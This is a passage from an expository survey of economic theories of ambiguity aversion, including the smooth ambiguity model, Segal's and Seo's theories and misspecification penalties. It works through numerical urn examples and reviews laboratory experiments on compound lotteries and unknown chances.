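In the working paper of the same title, Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2002) derive the formula from three assumptions. The first is that the person follows expected utility for bets on the wheel, with a utility function u. The second is that the person follows subjective expected utility for *second-order acts*, which are bets on which model is true, with a prior μ and a second utility function v. The third connects the first two. Each act has a matching second-order act that pays, if model m is true, the sure sum the person considers as good as the original act under m. The assumption is that the person finds the act and its match equally good.

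The third assumption replaces the bet on red with three sums of money, one for each composition, and v determines how much the person minds not knowing which sum applies. The function φ converts u into v, so that v(x) = φ(u(x)).

If φ is the square root, $40 has a utility of 0.6 for lotteries and √0.6, or 0.775, for bets on models. The person prefers a known 2/3 chance of $100 to a certain $40, since 0.667 is more than 0.6. The person also assigns a probability of 2/3 to winning a bet that pays $100 unless the urn holds 75 red balls, but prefers the $40 to this bet, since 0.667 is less than 0.775. So a concave φ makes the person more averse to risk about the urn's composition than to risk on the wheel. Klibanoff and his co-authors compare this to a manager who thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain expert is the best informed. The manager may regard that 20% as a much less informed guess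 than a 20% chance in a lottery, and may want to act on it more cautiously.

Anscombe and Aumann's way of measuring belief no longer works for such a person. A $100 bet that the urn holds 75 red balls has a value of 1/3, and so does a known 1/9 chance of the same prize. The matching chances for the three compositions therefore add up to 1/3, not 1. To find the prior, an observer has to compare bets on compositions with each other, as Savage did with bets on events.

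Klibanoff and colleagues also assume that u and v stay the same when the person learns which models are possible. The theory therefore makes predictions about the effect of new information, which maxmin doesn't. If the person learns that the urn doesn't hold 25 red balls, the prior becomes one half each for 50 and 75, φ is unchanged, and the bet on red should be worth 0.619. An expected-utility maximiser would value it at 0.625.

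### Moving the line between race and wheel

The economist William Neilson reached a similar formula with only a race and a wheel. He applied Savage's axioms to the race and von Neumann and Morgenstern's to the wheel. The result is *second-order expected utility*:

V(f) = sum over states s of P(s) × φ(u(f(s))),

where P(s) is the person's probability for state s and u(f(s)) is the expected utility of the lottery that f gives there.

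If the states are the three compositions, the calculation above applies, and the bet on red is worth a known chance of 0.478. If the states are the colours, the bet pays $100 for certain in one state and nothing in the other. The predictive probability of red is 0.5, so V = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and the bet is worth a known chance of only 0.25.

Under expected utility, both descriptions gave 0.5. They now give different values because listing the colours as states moves the randomness of the draw from the wheel to the race, where φ applies to it. Even an urn known to hold 50 red balls is worth 0.25 if the theorist lists its two colours as states. Neilson's φ measures an attitude to epistemic uncertainty only if the theorist has put all the known randomness on the wheel.

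Klibanoff and his co-authors' formula is less exposed to this. With the colours as states and the three compositions as models, the answer is again 0.478. It drops to 0.25 only if each model gives one colour probability 1, as in Marinacci's seismologist example, so the answer still depends on the choice of models.

The choice of states also determines which of Ellsberg's problems Neilson's formula can explain. If the states are colours, the formula satisfies Savage's sure-thing principle, so it can't fit the common answers to the three-colour problem. It can fit them if the states are the urn's possible compositions. Suppose that 30 of the 90 balls are red and that 0, 30 or 60 are black, with equal probability. If φ is the square root, the bet on red is worth 0.333 and the bet on black 0.216, while "red or yellow" is worth 0.637 and "black or yellow" 0.667.

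### Unknown chances as lotteries over lotteries

In 2009 the economist Kyoungwon Seo derived the smooth formula without asking anyone to bet on models. He allowed an early spin of the wheel, as Anscombe and Aumann had in 1963, but dropped their reversal of order axiom. In Seo's theory, a person values an early spin at the average of the values of the acts it might select. Suppose a fair coin, tossed before the draw, gives the person the bet on red or the bet on black. Each bet has a value of 0.691, so the toss does too, which makes it as good as a known 0.478 chance of $100. If the coin is tossed after the draw, the person has an even chance of $100 whatever the composition, so the toss is as good as a known chance of 0.5.

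An awkward consequence is that the person treats a compound lottery with known chances exactly like the urn. Suppose the person watches someone roll a die to choose between three wheels, which pay $100 with chances of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and everyone knows all the chances. The early spin again has a value of (0.5 + 0.707 + 0.866)/3 = 0.691, so the person values it at a known chance of 0.478. Someone who reduces compound lotteries multiplies out the chances and values it at 0.5. A person does this for every such lottery only if φ is a straight line, and then the person isn't averse to unknown chances either. In Seo's theory, therefore, an agent who reduces compound lotteries never makes Ellsberg's choices.

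Epstein (2010), in *A Paradox for the “Smooth Ambiguity” Model of Preference*, considers this a severe limit on the theory. Failing to multiply out known chances is arguably a mistake, but a rational person could plausibly dislike unknown chances. Experimenters have tested whether people who fail to multiply out known chances also tend to dislike unknown ones.

In 1987, Uzi Segal had already connected ambiguity with compound lotteries in a different way. *Cautious and Globally Ambiguity Averse* (Evren, 2017) restates his theory in Anscombe and Aumann's setting. Segal's decision maker has a prior over models and only one attitude to chance, which need not follow expected utility. This person replaces each model's lottery with an equally good sure sum, then values the resulting lottery over sums in the same way.

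Segal's main example was *rank-dependent utility*, which weights prizes as a Choquet bettor would but derives the capacity from known chances. If the person values a chance p of $100 at p², the three compositions make the bet on red worth 0.0625, 0.25 or 0.5625. In the second stage, the best of these gets a weight of (1/3)² = 1/9. The best two together get (2/3)² = 4/9, which leaves 3/9 for the middle one and 5/9 for the worst. The bet on the unknown urn is therefore worth 0.181, compared with 0.5² = 0.25 for the half-red urn. This is the same value as a known chance of about 0.425 of winning $100.

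Unlike Seo's agent, this person breaks independence on a single spin of the wheel. If $40 has a value of 0.6, the person prefers it to a 0.75 chance of $100, which has a value of 0.5625. Now suppose a fair coin pays $100 on heads and gives one of these two options on tails. With the $40, the gamble is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70. With the 0.75 chance, the total chance of $100 is 0.875, which is worth 0.766. The person now prefers the gamble with the 0.75 chance, although heads pays the same in both gambles. The French economist Maurice Allais published well-known examples of such violations in 1953. In Segal's theory, Ellsberg's choices require a failure of reduction, which in turn requires a failure of independence.

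Evren proves a kind of converse, in which any attitude to chance that violates independence produces either Ellsberg's pattern or its opposite for some prior over three states. To guarantee ambiguity aversion for every prior, the attitude must satisfy *negative certainty independence*. Under this condition, if a person likes a lottery at least as much as a sure prize, mixing both with the same third lottery can't make them prefer the mixture containing the sure prize. Rank-dependent utility usually violates this condition, and Evren gives a four-state example where rank-dependent utility leads to a liking for ambiguity under the conditions Segal had used to derive ambiguity aversion with two states.

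### Epstein's second urn

Epstein's main target was Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji's second assumption, that people follow subjective expected utility when they bet on models. His first thought experiment adds an urn of labels to a small version of Ellsberg's three-colour problem. The label urn holds three balls. One has the label r, and each of the others has either b or g, in unknown proportion. Someone draws a label, which decides the contents of a main urn of three balls:

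| Label drawn | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| b | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| g | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The person can bet on the colour of a ball from the main urn or on the label. The label urn is itself an Ellsberg urn, so people who dislike ambiguity should prefer a bet on r to a bet on b, but a bet on "b or g" to a bet on "r or g". If the colours are the states, each label corresponds to a model and a bet on the label is a second-order act, so the second assumption rules out these choices. Epstein argues that if people treat the urns differently, the label urn should bother them more, because they have no information about the split between b and g but know that the chance of drawing blue from the main urn is at least 1/9.

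A variation challenges the separation of belief from attitude. The label urn now holds 90 balls, of which 30 are labelled r. In one scenario the person knows nothing about how the other 60 are divided between b and g, and in the other they learn that each label has at least 20. A bet on blue from the main urn should be more attractive in the second scenario, because it is less ambiguous. But the symmetry between b and g, and the unchanged value of a bet on r, give each label a prior probability of one third in both scenarios. If φ is the square root, the bet on blue is therefore worth 0.216 in both. A theorist could explain the difference in attractiveness by changing φ between scenarios, but then φ isn't a stable trait. Several economists had estimated φ from choices between Ellsberg urns and then used that estimate to explain share prices. Epstein found this unjustified.

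Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2012), in *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model*, reply that Epstein's states contain too little detail. Information should rule something out, and learning about the mix of labels rules out none of the three labels that might come up. They make each state a pair of a label and a colour, and let each possible composition of the label urn be a model. In their version the label urn holds six balls, two of them labelled r, so there are between zero and four with the label b. If these five compositions are equally likely and φ is the square root, the bets are worth the following known chances:

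| | No further information | At least one b and one g |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on label r | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Bet on label b | 0.252 | 0.318 |
| Bet on red | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Bet on blue | 0.312 | 0.327 |

As Epstein expected, the person dislikes the ambiguous bets on both urns, dislikes them more for the label urn, and dislikes them less after learning more. Only the prior differs between the columns. If the person learns the exact mix of labels, only one model is left, and they multiply out the chances like anyone who follows expected utility. Klibanoff and colleagues conclude that their theory, unlike Seo's, doesn't imply that people fail to reduce known compound lotteries.

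Epstein had partly foreseen this answer. He objected that if a theorist can always add detail to the states, no choices could ever refute the second assumption, especially if the label urn exists only in the person's mind. The reply cites the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner's rule that states should be detailed enough to cover the information on which the decision may depend. A theorist can apply this rule before seeing any choices.

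The rule preserves the separation in this example, but a bet on blue is worth 0.216 under one description and 0.312 under the other. It also moves Epstein's problem up a level, to bets on the composition of the label urn. These are now second-order acts, for which the person must still obey the sure-thing principle. Klibanoff and his co-authors answer that people can treat such events as ambiguous in the sense of Ellsberg's two-colour problem. In the earlier urn, for example, the matching chances for "75 red" and "not 75 red" are 1/9 and 4/9, which sum to less than 1. They are right, but the three-colour pattern remains impossible for these bets.

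Epstein's second thought experiment involves no bets on models. People on opposite sides of the planet, who have never been in contact, each fill an urn with 50 balls, each red or blue. A bettor can bet on red from either urn or let a fair coin choose between the two bets. Under maxmin, the coin is no improvement on either bet alone if the worst cases for the two urns can occur together. Under the smooth theory, it is an improvement. Suppose each urn gives red with chance 0.25 or 0.75, equally likely and independent of the other. With φ the square root, each bet is worth 0.467 and the mixture 0.483, because half the time one urn is good and the other bad. Klibanoff and his co-authors find spreading the risk this way intuitive. Epstein objects that the same benefit would arise if everyone knew how the urns were filled, so it reflects a failure to reduce compound lotteries and not a dislike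 of ambiguity. He knew of no experiment that had tested it.

### Finding the models in a person's choices

Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derive the smooth formula from preferences over Anscombe–Aumann acts alone, without second-order acts. Their main axiom weakens both Savage's sure-thing principle and Anscombe and Aumann's independence. They give special attention to people who believe that data could reveal the true model, as an endless series of draws would reveal the composition of the urn.

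Ozbek (2026), in *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity*, explains that when there are finitely many states, this belief divides them into groups, one for each model. For the three-composition urn, the states could be the six pairs of a composition and a colour, so each composition would form a group of two. The person follows expected utility within a group and applies φ across groups. Aleatoric uncertainty is then uncertainty within a group, and epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which group contains the true state.

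An observer can look for the groups by offering small trades, starting from an act that gives the same utility in all six states. If the urn holds 25 red balls, red has a chance of 1/4 and black 3/4. Raising the utility of red in that composition by 0.03 and lowering that of black by 0.01 leaves the expected utility unchanged, so the person is indifferent to this trade and to its opposite. Between two compositions, a φ like the square root allows no rate of exchange at which the person is indifferent to both, because the loss outweighs the gain in at least one direction. The method fails if φ is a straight line, since the person is then indifferent to trades in both directions, at some rate, between any two states. It also fails if the states are only the colours of a single ball, because a red ball is possible under all three compositions.

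Ozbek uses these trades to study people whose dislike of ambiguity changes as they become better off. In the *implicit* smooth model, both the prior and φ can depend on the value of the act itself. An act has value v if

sum over models m of μᵥ(m) × φᵥ(U(a, m)) = φᵥ(v),

where the subscript marks the prior and the φ that apply at that level of utility. By repeating the trades at different levels, an observer can test whether a person who minds ambiguity less when better off has changed their beliefs, their attitude or both. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji's formula is the special case in which neither changes. A companion paper, Ozbek (2026), *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity*, lets the capacity in Schmeidler's theory vary in the same way, but can't tell a change in belief from a change in attitude.

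### Combining the models before valuing the bet

The smooth theory values a bet under each model and then combines the results. Van Oosten and Wang (2025), in *Aggregate then evaluate*, point out that a person could instead settle on a single distribution for the bet and then value that distribution. In their example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or yellow. The options are a bet that pays $4 on red, one that pays $6 on blue, one that pays $5 on yellow, and a certain $1.

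Evaluating first means working out 61 values for the bet on blue, one for each possible number of blue balls, and then combining them. Aggregating first means choosing one number for blue, say 0.25, and one for yellow, say 0.28. These add up to 0.53, less than the known 2/3 chance of "blue or yellow", so the person is averse to ambiguity. With these numbers, someone who cares only about average winnings values the bets on blue, yellow and red at $1.50, $1.40 and $1.33, and ranks all three above the sure dollar. Someone whose utility is the square root of the winnings ranks the sure dollar first, then red, yellow and blue.

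Choquet expected utility fits this second procedure, since the capacity turns each act into a distribution, which is then valued by its expected utility. Van Oosten and Wang generalise Choquet expected utility by allowing other ways of valuing the distribution, such as rank-dependent utility. In their theory, a person can depart from expected utility on the wheel and still have a separate attitude to ambiguity. They regard the two procedures as equally reasonable and don't claim to know which better describes how people think.

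### When none of the models is true

In the theories so far, one of the person's models is correct. But the person who fills the urn may have miscounted, or the red balls may be slightly heavier and sink to the bottom. In *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025) add a third layer of uncertainty for someone who fears that every model on the list is wrong. They call a model *structured* if the person has reasons to take it seriously, as with the three compositions. All other probability distributions are *unstructured models*, which have no theory behind them and serve only to test how badly things could go.

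The value of an act f is

V(f) = the minimum, over all distributions p, of (expected utility of f under p + C(p, Q)),

where Q is the set of structured models and C(p, Q) is a penalty that measures how far p is from the nearest of them. The penalty is zero for the structured models themselves. The person therefore considers the worst case, but gives less weight to a bad distribution the more far-fetched it is.

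A common penalty is λ times the relative entropy, a standard measure of the distance between two distributions. A smaller λ means a greater fear that the models are wrong. With λ = 1, the person values the bet on red from the three-composition urn at 0.172. This minimum is the sum of a chance of red of about 0.109, well below the chance in any of the three compositions, and a penalty of 0.063. With λ = 10 the value is 0.241, and as λ grows it approaches 0.25, the maxmin value for the three compositions. Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues describe a maxmin decision maker as neutral about misspecification, because this person is cautious about which model is right but doesn't worry that all of them could be wrong.

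The two kinds of caution give different values when the list contains only one model. If the person has counted 50 red balls and doubts only whether the draw is fair, the bet is worth 0.5 under both maxmin and the smooth theory. With λ = 1, the fear of misspecification lowers its value to 0.380. The colours have to be the states because the person no longer trusts the chances of the draw enough to model it as a roulette wheel.

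Cerreia-Vioglio and his co-authors show that Gilboa and Schmeidler's certainty independence would imply neutrality about misspecification. Their weaker axiom lets the ranking of two acts mixed with a constant act depend on the proportion of the constant act, but not on which constant act is used. In the example with λ = 1, the bet on red from the counted urn is slightly worse than a known 0.39 chance of $100. If each option is instead received with a one in ten chance, and otherwise nothing, the bet on red becomes better, with a value of 0.049 against 0.039. This happens because, with less at stake, the penalty for imagining a distorted draw outweighs most of the loss the distortion could cause.

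## What experiments show about known, compound and unknown chances

People who avoid the unknown urn could dislike several things about it. The bet has two stages, since someone fills the urn and then someone draws a ball. Nobody states the chances for the first stage. The urn's contents are a fact that the bettor could have known but doesn't. Ellsberg's unknown urn combines all of these features, so his problems can't show which one puts people off. Experimenters have since built urns and decks of cards with only some of these features.

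### Four urns

It is easy to create two stages without any unknown chances, because an experimenter can use a random device for both. Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, offered students at the University of British Columbia bets on four urns, each holding ten balls that were red or black:

- Urn 1 holds five balls of each colour.
- Urn 2 holds an unknown number of each.
- Urn 3 holds a number of red balls that a ticket decides, drawn from a bag with one ticket for each number from 0 to 10.
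- Urn 4 holds either ten red balls or none, with equal chance.

The students picked a colour for each urn and then named the lowest price at which they would sell the bet. A computer generated random offers, and a student sold a bet only if the offer was above their price. Naming a false price could therefore only hurt students who follow expected utility, though the method can distort other students' prices somewhat. A correct colour paid 2 Canadian dollars in a first round with 104 students and 20 dollars in a second round with 38.

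Multiplying out the chances gives an even chance of winning for urns 1, 3 and 4. Theories of ambiguity make different predictions about whether people will treat these urns alike. The table shows the known chance that is as good as a bet on each urn, calculated with the same formulas as before.

| | Urn 1 | Urn 3 | Urn 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maxmin or Choquet expected utility | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
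| Segal's theory, with a chance p valued at p² | 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
| Seo's theory, with φ the square root | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

Segal's decision maker is indifferent between urns 1 and 4 because each has only one uncertain stage. Seo's decision maker dislikes uncertainty about an urn's composition, which is the only uncertainty in urn 4.

In the first round the average prices were $1.06 for urn 1, $0.95 for urn 4, $0.93 for urn 3 and $0.88 for urn 2, the unknown urn. The order was the same at the higher stakes. How each student priced the urns matters more than these averages. Halevy counted students as reducing compound lotteries if they set the same price for urns 1, 3 and 4, and as neutral to ambiguity if they set the same price for urns 1 and 2. Of the 23 students who reduced, 22 were neutral to ambiguity, compared with only 6 of the 119 who didn't. If the two traits were unrelated,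 four or five of the 23 would have been neutral. Halevy concluded that failure to reduce compound lotteries is "the underlying factor of the Ellsberg paradox", which is close to what Seo's theory implies.

Seventeen of those 22 students priced every urn at exactly half the prize. They may have worked out the average winnings, or they may have simply repeated a round number, in which case their answers are weak evidence about either trait. Halevy found that the association remained significant without these 17, but it then depends on very few people.

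Halevy also used the prices of urns 1, 3 and 4 to sort the students by theory. About 58 came closest to Segal's and another 58 to Seo's. The rankings of 47 students matched neither theory exactly, so Halevy assigned them to the nearer one. He did not use the price of the unknown urn in the sorting, so it could serve as a test. In Segal's group, students who preferred urn 4 to urn 3 tended to mark down the unknown urn, as the theory requires. In Seo's group, students who marked it down tended to prefer urn 3 to urn 4. These tendencies roughly cancelled out over the whole sample, so an analysis of the average student would have missed both.

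Maxmin and Choquet expected utility fit the results poorly by comparison. In Anscombe and Aumann's setting, a person who follows either theory and dislikes ambiguity would price urns 1, 3 and 4 equally and the unknown urn lower. One of the 142 students did so.

### People who multiply and still avoid the unknown urn

Abdellaoui, Klibanoff and Placido (2015), in *Experiments on Compound Risk in Relation to Simple Risk and to Ambiguity*, repeated the comparison in France. Halevy's result posed a problem for the smooth theory that Klibanoff had helped to develop, which allows people to dislike unknown chances while multiplying out known ones. The sample was 115 students, 75 of them from an elite engineering school. The students chose between bets with a €50 prize and various sure amounts, and the experimenters paid them for one choice picked at random.

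One student filled the unknown urn by drawing two covered balls from a bag of twelve in front of everyone, so neither the students nor the experimenters knew the balls' colours. One of the three compound lotteries copied this procedure with a bag whose contents the students could see. If anything, this should have encouraged the students to think of the unknown urn as a two-stage lottery.

| | Vancouver, 2007 | France, 2015 |
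|---|---|---|
| Reduce, and neutral to ambiguity | 22 | 13 |
| Reduce, but not neutral | 1 | 4 |
| Do not reduce, but neutral | 6 | 17 |
| Do not reduce, and not neutral | 113 | 81 |

The two traits still occurred together more often than chance would explain, but the link was weaker. More than half of the ambiguity-neutral students in France failed to reduce compound lotteries, compared with 6 out of 28 in Vancouver, a statistically significant difference. The evidence that people can reduce compound lotteries and still avoid ambiguity is more limited, since it comes from four students, all engineers.

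Abdellaoui and colleagues found that only 20% of the engineers were neutral to ambiguity, against 37.5% of the other students. If ambiguity aversion came from trouble with multiplying chances, people with mathematical training should show less of it. About 15% of each group reduced compound lotteries, which suggests that people who know how to multiply chances don't necessarily price bets accordingly.

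Another of their experiments, with 94 students, varied the chance of winning. On average, students valued a compound lottery €0.36 below the equivalent simple one when the chance was 1/12, €1.20 below when it was 1/2, and €2.23 below when it was 11/12. Most experiments on this question use even chances, so their results may not apply to very low or very high chances.

### Teaching people to multiply

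An association between the two attitudes is consistent with either one producing the other. People may dislike the unknown urn because they see it as a compound lottery. Or they may treat a compound lottery like an unknown urn because they can't work out the chance of winning.

In *On the Psychological Foundations of Ambiguity and Compound Risk Aversion*, Wu, Fehr and colleagues (2024) tested this with 130 students in Hamburg, none of whom studied a subject with much mathematics. They taught half of the students to reduce compound lotteries by multiplying probabilities, and taught the other half three rules of Dutch grammar.

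Wu and colleagues then measured attitudes with matching chances, as Anscombe and Aumann had proposed. They subtracted the sum of the matching chances for an event and its opposite from 100%. Someone whose matching chances for red and black are 30% each scores 40%, and someone who maximises expected utility scores zero. The bets were on coloured stones in sealed envelopes and on whether the share price of a company listed in Hong Kong had been above a certain level on a given day.

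| | Learned Dutch grammar | Learned to reduce lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Could reduce a symmetric compound lottery | 55% | 83% |
| Aversion to a symmetric compound lottery | 14.4% | 2.3% |
| Aversion to an envelope of unknown contents | 22.2% | 17.8% |
| Aversion to the share-price bet | 26.2% | 21.4% |
| Correlation between aversion to the compound lottery and to the unknown envelope | 0.64 | −0.01 |

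The lesson removed most of the aversion to compound lotteries but had no significant effect on aversion to unknown chances. This fits the idea that people avoid compound lotteries because they can't calculate the overall chances, which are then effectively unknown to them. It doesn't fit the idea that people avoid unknown urns because they see them as compound lotteries, since the lesson should then have reduced both aversions.

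The result is imprecise, though. Aversion to the unknown envelope was 4.4 points lower in the group that learned to reduce lotteries, with a standard error of about 4 points. The true effect could be zero, or it could be a fall of around 12 points, more than half of the aversion in the other group. The correlation also vanishes partly because compound-lottery scores vary little once nearly everyone scores close to zero.

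Abdellaoui and colleagues mention another teaching experiment, in which Halevy found in 2012 that only 20–30% of participants still treated known and unknown chances differently after learning to reduce compound lotteries. This conflicts with the result of the other experiment, and it isn't clear why.

### Unknown chances with the number of stages held fixed

Another way to separate the two features is to compare bets that all have two stages. *Three Layers of Uncertainty* (Aydogan, Berger and colleagues, 2023) did this with decks of red and black cards. The experiment distinguished risk from *model ambiguity*, where people know the possible models but not their chances, and from misspecification, where all the models considered may be wrong. It was the first to test the fear of misspecification in a laboratory.

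The 125 students, at Bocconi University in Milan, could win €20 by guessing the colour of a card. They had different information about the deck it came from:

| Type of bet | What the student knows about the deck |
|---|---|
| Simple risk | Half of its cards are black |
| Compound risk | It comes from a pile in which half of the decks are all black and half all red |
| Model ambiguity | It comes from a pile of all-black and all-red decks, in unknown proportion |
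| Misspecification | At least half of the pile consists of all-black and all-red decks, in unknown proportion, and the rest may have any mix |

A second version replaced the all-black and all-red decks with decks that were 75% and 25% black. It also included a deck whose mix the students knew nothing about.

Compound risk and model ambiguity have the same two stages and the same two kinds of deck, and differ only in whether the student knows how common each kind is. Students gave up an average of 8.4% of the expected payoff, or about 84 cents out of €10, to face compound risk instead of model ambiguity. They gave up a further 5.3% to avoid misspecification. The 8.4% can't come from a belief that one kind of deck was more common, because students could choose which colour to bet on. A student who suspected that the pile contained more black decks could bet on black and prefer that bet to compound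 risk.

The students also disliked compound risk compared with simple risk, so both the stages and the unknown chances matter. None of the theories explains both effects. Segal's and Seo's theories treat an unknown pile like a known one with the same probabilities, so they can't explain why students would pay to move from one to the other. Maxmin and the usual reading of the smooth theory allow for that payment, but not for a dislike of compound risk.

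Aydogan and colleagues ran two further experiments to check these conclusions. The first used 84 professionals at an actuaries' congress in Berlin, who had an average of 13 years' experience in insurance and finance. They could win €200, although only one in ten was paid. Unknown chances and doubtful models played a similar part in their choices, whereas actuaries should have been largely free of these effects if they came from confusion about probability. The second experiment used 740 students online, each of whom saw only one of the three kinds of two-stage bet. It supported the same distinctions, so they don't depend on people comparing those bets side by side. The students also saw the simple deck and the wholly unknown one, however, so they could still make some comparisons.

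### Betting on one's own ignorance

None of this explains why unknown chances bother people. One answer from psychology is that people dislike betting on subjects they feel ignorant about, and don't mind missing probabilities as such.

*Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum, 2021) describes a 1991 experiment by Chip Heath and Amos Tversky that used football games and the 1988 American presidential election. Students who thought they knew about football but not politics would rather bet on their own prediction for a game than on a draw of poker chips with the same chance of success. On the election, they preferred the chips. Students who knew about politics but not football did the reverse. Neither football games nor elections come with given chances, so a general dislike of unknown chances can't explain this pattern.

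Heath and Tversky's explanation was that a bet brings credit or blame as well as a payoff. Someone who bets on a topic they don't understand looks foolish if they lose and merely lucky if they win. This connects with Fox and Ulkumen's two kinds of uncertainty. In later work by Fox and others, people gave more credit and blame for predictions about things that seemed knowable, such as whether one has answered a trivia question correctly, and spoke of good and bad luck when things seemed random, such as a coin toss.

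Ignorance might feel worse when someone else knows more. This is usually the case with an unknown urn, because somebody filled it. Clare Chow and Rakesh Sarin tested this in 2002 with bets on which of two apples had more seeds. People would pay more for the bet while the apples were whole than after someone else had cut them open and counted the seeds, although they themselves knew equally little in both cases. Halevy reports that, in a version with urns, Chow and Sarin found that people ranked a bet whose chances nobody could know between a bet with known chances and a bet on an ordinary unknown urn.

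The effect doesn't require a better-informed person, though. In the French experiment, nobody knew which balls were in the unknown urn, and 74% of the students still valued it differently from the known one. In Hamburg, participants kept the envelopes on their desks and could open them afterwards to check that nobody had cheated, but aversion to the unknown envelope was 22% in the group that had learned Dutch grammar.

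Fox and colleagues qualify Heath and Tversky's account by proposing that people avoid betting on matters they know little about only to the extent that those matters seem knowable. On this view, randomness makes an ambiguous bet more attractive because someone who knows little could still win by luck.

One test adds a bet to Ellsberg's problem. An urn holds three balls, each red or black, in unknown proportion. A person who picks red can bet that a ball drawn from the urn will be red, or that most of the balls in it are red. The table gives the chance of winning each bet.

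| Red balls in the urn | Bet that the drawn ball is red | Bet that most balls are red |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

If the person has no reason to favour either colour, both bets have an even chance overall. Someone who bets on red can win the draw when only one ball is red and lose it when two are, and these effects cancel out. But the bet on the majority involves only epistemic uncertainty, because the urn's contents are already fixed, while the bet on the draw also involves aleatoric uncertainty. Fox and colleagues therefore expect people who dislike ambiguity to prefer the known urn to the draw, and the draw to the majority. In their experiments, which covered both urns and real-world events, ambiguity-averse people tended to prefer bets in which chance made up a larger share of the uncertainty, and this preference was stronger the less they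 knew about the subject.

This explains how the same person can avoid the unknown urn and still like some compound gambles. The draw from the three-ball urn has two stages and the bet on the majority has one, so a simple dislike of compound lotteries wrongly predicts a preference for the bet on the majority. Segal's theory makes the same wrong prediction. If each number of red balls is equally likely and a chance p has a value of p², the bet on the majority is equivalent to a known chance of 0.5 under the theory, and the draw to a known chance of only 0.42.

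The smooth theory predicts the right order for these urns. With φ the square root, the draw is as good as a known chance of 0.36 and the bet on the majority as good as 0.25. The theory is harder to reconcile with two other findings from Fox and colleagues. They report that the liking for an element of chance can lead people to choose a stochastically dominated option, one with worse chances of winning, and that describing an uncertain prospect as more random or more knowable could make it more or less attractive. The smooth theory can fit a change of description only if the description changes the person's models, prior or φ. Fox and colleagues prefer theories in which people can weight events differently depending on the source of the uncertainty, but such theories could also fit many other patterns.

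The hypothesis also doesn't explain why most students priced Halevy's urn 3 above or below the urn with known contents. The ticket that determines urn 3's contents is as random as the draw that follows, so nobody is betting on their ignorance of a fact. A better explanation is that the odds were hard to calculate, a difficulty the Hamburg lesson largely removed.

### Fifty choices from each person

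In the experiments so far, people answer questions about a few bets that either win or lose. Researchers can tell from so few answers that someone departs from expected utility, but not whether a theory of ambiguity would describe that person any better or whether the person is just inconsistent.

*Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a 2014 experiment by David Ahn and co-authors, in which 154 people each made 50 choices. For each choice, they divided a budget among three accounts, only one of which would pay out. One account had a known chance of 1/3, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in an unknown way, like black and yellow in Ellsberg's three-colour problem. The prices of the accounts changed from one choice to the next. The paper compares the results with those of 168 other people who did the same task knowing that each account had a chance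 of 1/3.

Someone who dislikes ambiguity can avoid it by putting equal amounts in the two accounts with unknown chances, because the payment is then the same whichever of them pays out. One participant did this almost every time, even when one of the two was much cheaper.

Dembo and colleagues measure how well a theory fits by calculating how far they would have to shrink a person's budgets before the choices no longer conflicted with the theory. A score of 1 means there is no conflict. A score of 0.9 means that, if the theory were true, the person's mistakes would have wasted up to 10% of the money. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the person's utility for money. The table gives the share of the 154 participants who scored above 0.9.

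| Theory | Share above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, with a chance of 1/3 for each account | 28.6% |
| α-maxmin, which gives extra weight to the worse or the better of the unknown accounts | 39.6% |
| A chance of 1/3 for each account, but not necessarily expected utility | 44.8% |
| Whichever of the previous two fits the person better | 50.0% |
| Any theory that treats the unknown accounts alike and respects the known chances | 68.2% |

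None of the participants followed expected utility perfectly, and only 20 made choices that could have come from maximising any utility function. But the group facing unknown chances came about as close to expected utility as the group facing known ones, with no significant difference between their scores.

The kind of departure did change. When all the chances were known, most of the gap between people's choices and expected utility came from inconsistencies that no sensible theory of risk could explain. With unknown chances, a broad class of theories that allow for ambiguity could account for about half of the gap. Some of this improvement is expected, since a broader class of theories fits more choices. To check for this, Dembo and colleagues simulated people who had a single set of probabilities and made random mistakes. The broader class improved the fit more for real people than for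 the simulated ones.

No single theory did well for everyone. α-maxmin fitted better for 66 people, a single set of probabilities without expected utility fitted better for 69, and the two tied for the remaining 19. Dembo and colleagues didn't test the smooth theory directly, because its prior, φ and utility are unobserved and its conditions are too hard to check without assuming particular formulas. The smooth theory belongs to the broad class in the last row of the table, so it can't have fitted more than 68.2% of people at this level.

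### How common and how stable ambiguity aversion is

Estimates of how many people are ambiguity averse depend heavily on how researchers count them. In Vancouver 80% of students gave the known and unknown urns different prices, and in France 74% did. These figures include people who liked ambiguity, and in Vancouver a difference of a few cents was enough to count. Ahn and his co-authors instead tested whether each person's 50 choices differed from expected utility by more than random error would explain, and for a majority they couldn't rule out expected utility. So the same person could easily count as non-neutral in one experiment and as an expected-utility maximiser in another.

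The portfolio experiment also suggests that strong ambiguity aversion is unusual. In the α-maxmin formula that Dembo and colleagues tested, α = 0.5 corresponds to expected utility and α = 1 to complete caution. The typical person's best-fitting value was slightly above 0.5, and nearly everyone's was below 0.65. At 0.65, a person treats the worse of the two unknown accounts as if its chance were 0.43 instead of 0.33.

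How experimenters pay people may hide some of their ambiguity aversion. Many pay for one randomly chosen decision, to stop people from spreading their risks across the session. But someone who bets on red in one question and black in another can use the random choice between the questions as a hedge. Aurélien Baillon, Halevy and Chen Li found in 2022 that paying this way roughly halved measured aversion. Halevy avoided the problem in his 2007 experiment by paying for every bet. Dembo and colleagues argue that such hedging matters little in the portfolio experiment, because people couldn't foresee the later budgets and coordinate their choices.

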